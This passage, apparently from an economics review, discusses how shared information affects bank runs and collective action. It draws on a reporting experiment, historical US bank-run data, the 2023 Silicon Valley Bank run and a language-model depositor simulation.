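|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 13% | 56% |

When two reports are enough, her report changes the outcome only if exactly one other person reports, and shared signals make that less likely. When all five are needed, shared signals make it much more likely that the other four will report.

Khanna and Xia tested this in *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026). Participants paid a cost to report content, and the group benefited if there were enough reports to remove harmful material. Khanna and Xia varied how often group members saw the same signal, without changing how accurate each person's signal was. They also varied the threshold number of reports required for removal. They planned for 576 participants in 12 sessions. More similar information lowered reporting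 by 17 percentage points when the threshold was low and raised it by 34 points when the threshold was high.

Higher participation didn't always leave people better off. At every threshold, participants overestimated the chance that their own report would be decisive. Intermediate thresholds were the only ones where their beliefs about this chance changed with similarity as the true chance did, and the only ones where more reporting brought more success and higher welfare. At near-unanimous thresholds, people overestimated how much greater similarity raised their chance of being decisive, and welfare fell.

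The experiment strongly supports the theory of collective action, but it doesn't directly test the earlier theorem that similarity adds equilibria to coordination games. As Basak and colleagues note, collective-action games lack strategic complementarity. Once enough people have reported, one more report achieves nothing. The 17-point fall comes from the temptation to leave reporting to others, and depositors in the two-depositor game have no such temptation.

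The demanding threshold comes closer to a pure coordination game. If removal needed every member's report, a person would report only if she was confident enough that all the others would, and nobody reporting would always be an equilibrium. An analyst who expected that equilibrium would have predicted that similarity had no effect. One who expected the largest equilibrium would have predicted that reporting could only rise, and it did rise at the demanding threshold. But we cannot tell from the average reporting rate whether similarity also made the worst outcome easier to sustain elsewhere. A direct test would have many groups play the bank game at different levels of bank strength, with signals that were more or less alike. Based on the theorem, we would look for runs appearing at some fairly strong banks and disappearing at some fairly weak ones.

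### Do runs strike sound banks?

Outside the laboratory, depositors aren't given a table of payoffs, so an economist who studies a run afterwards has to guess what they knew. Correia and colleagues assembled the largest body of evidence by using language models to search American newspapers from 1863 to 1934, and found 3,984 runs on individual banks. For most of that period there was no federal deposit insurance, so depositors had good reason to watch their banks and each other.

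Depositors ran on sound banks, though less often than on weak ones. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, but most runs did not end in failure. In the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that faced a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run.

Runs were more common at weak banks, which fits global games and risk dominance but would also happen if many of those banks were already insolvent. A bank's finances predicted runs much less well than they predicted failures. Correia and colleagues explained runs better when they added news from outside the bank, such as a fall in the stock market, local business failures or a run on another bank in town. A rule that made behaviour depend only on a bank's measured strength would leave out the role of such news.

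Runs were more likely to end in the bank's failure when they followed a rise in local business failures, which suggests that depositors were reacting to real losses. Failure was less likely when the runs followed runs on other local banks, apparently because nervous depositors were withdrawing from healthy banks too.

Correia and colleagues singled out 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, because these resemble the pure panics in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Only 11% of the banks (about six) failed, and those were weak or fraudulent.

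This is strong evidence against the idea that false rumours often destroyed sound banks. It is weaker evidence about equilibrium selection, because a bank that survived a run may never have had a run equilibrium. If the bank went on to repay everyone, a depositor who stayed lost little, and staying was perhaps the better choice whatever the others did. In that case, depositors ran by mistake because they couldn't tell a sound bank from an unsound one. Correia and colleagues lean towards explanations of this kind.

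But as described earlier, investors and other banks helped many of the surviving banks, and in 28% of the runs without failure, the bank temporarily suspended withdrawals. These measures changed the payoffs after the run had begun. Some of the banks might have collapsed without them, so their survival doesn't prove that a self-fulfilling collapse was impossible.

The absence of runs is just as hard to interpret, because a bank whose depositors are playing the better of two equilibria looks the same as a bank with only one equilibrium. Depositors ran on only 0.39% of national banks in an average year, and on 1.4% in crisis years. These low rates would make adversarial selection a poor forecast if many of the other banks had a run equilibrium, but they would be no evidence about selection if nearly all of those banks were too strong to have one.

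The damage from a run is easier to measure, and it matters to a regulator deciding how much to pay for protection. At banks that survived a run, deposits and loans each fell by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets and stayed lower for more than four years. The effects were small at strong banks. Runs on weak banks were associated with a 5% fall in a measure of local manufacturing, while runs that newspapers blamed on confusion had no significant effect on local activity.

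### Twitter and Silicon Valley Bank

A bank in 1900 had time to find a lender or close its doors while depositors queued, but depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Axios reported that Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury Secretary, argued that a run that fast could endanger a bank no matter how well regulators had supervised its capital and liquidity. If she is right, the record from before 1934 may understate the danger that runs pose to strong banks today.

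Cookson and colleagues examined whether social media helps push depositors into the bad equilibrium. They measured each bank's exposure by how much Twitter users had discussed it before the crisis, which avoids counting posts that the crisis itself provoked. They found that banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run than other banks. Among banks already vulnerable to runs, those with more exposure also had larger withdrawals in early 2023. In hourly data from the run, bursts of Twitter attention predicted further falls in share prices, especially at the vulnerable banks and when users shared the posts widely.

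Attention mattered and negative sentiment didn't, which we might expect if people used Twitter to learn what others were looking at. Readers of a widely shared post can infer that many other depositors have probably seen it. But widely shared posts also spread facts, and Silicon Valley Bank had real losses for people to discover. The study can't separate depositors who learned about a bank from those who learned about each other, so it doesn't measure the effect of information similarity on its own. In addition, share prices reflect the decisions of investors, who had reason to sell if they merely expected depositors to run.

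Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payments data to identify run-like outflows at 22 banks in March 2023. A small number of large depositors accounted for these outflows, which complicates the view that social media moved a crowd. A few dozen company treasurers who know each other can coordinate by telephone. Christoph Schiller, one of Cookson's co-authors, told Axios that researchers used to discuss what would happen if depositors could coordinate, which had been difficult in practice. In most of the models above, depositors who could coordinate would agree to keep their money in the bank. In 2023 communication seems to have helped them withdraw it, perhaps because those who withdrew first could expect to be paid in full.

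Researchers can vary one channel at a time in a simulation, which they can't do with the events of 2023. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used a language model to play depositors who read each other's posts and decide whether to withdraw, on a network modelled on Twitter activity in March 2023. Closer connections among a bank's depositors made runs faster and more likely, even when the bank's condition was the same. The risk of failure spreading between banks rose sharply once about 10% of distress information spilled over from one bank to another. The simulation also reproduced the order in which banks failed in 2023, but this is a weak test because the language model may have learned from accounts of the crisis. Rajan and Ruaño checked that the simulated depositors behaved broadly like people in a laboratory bank run, and they present the results as a proof of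 concept, not a forecast. The simulation can suggest which connections to measure, but regulators can't use it to determine which equilibrium real depositors will play.
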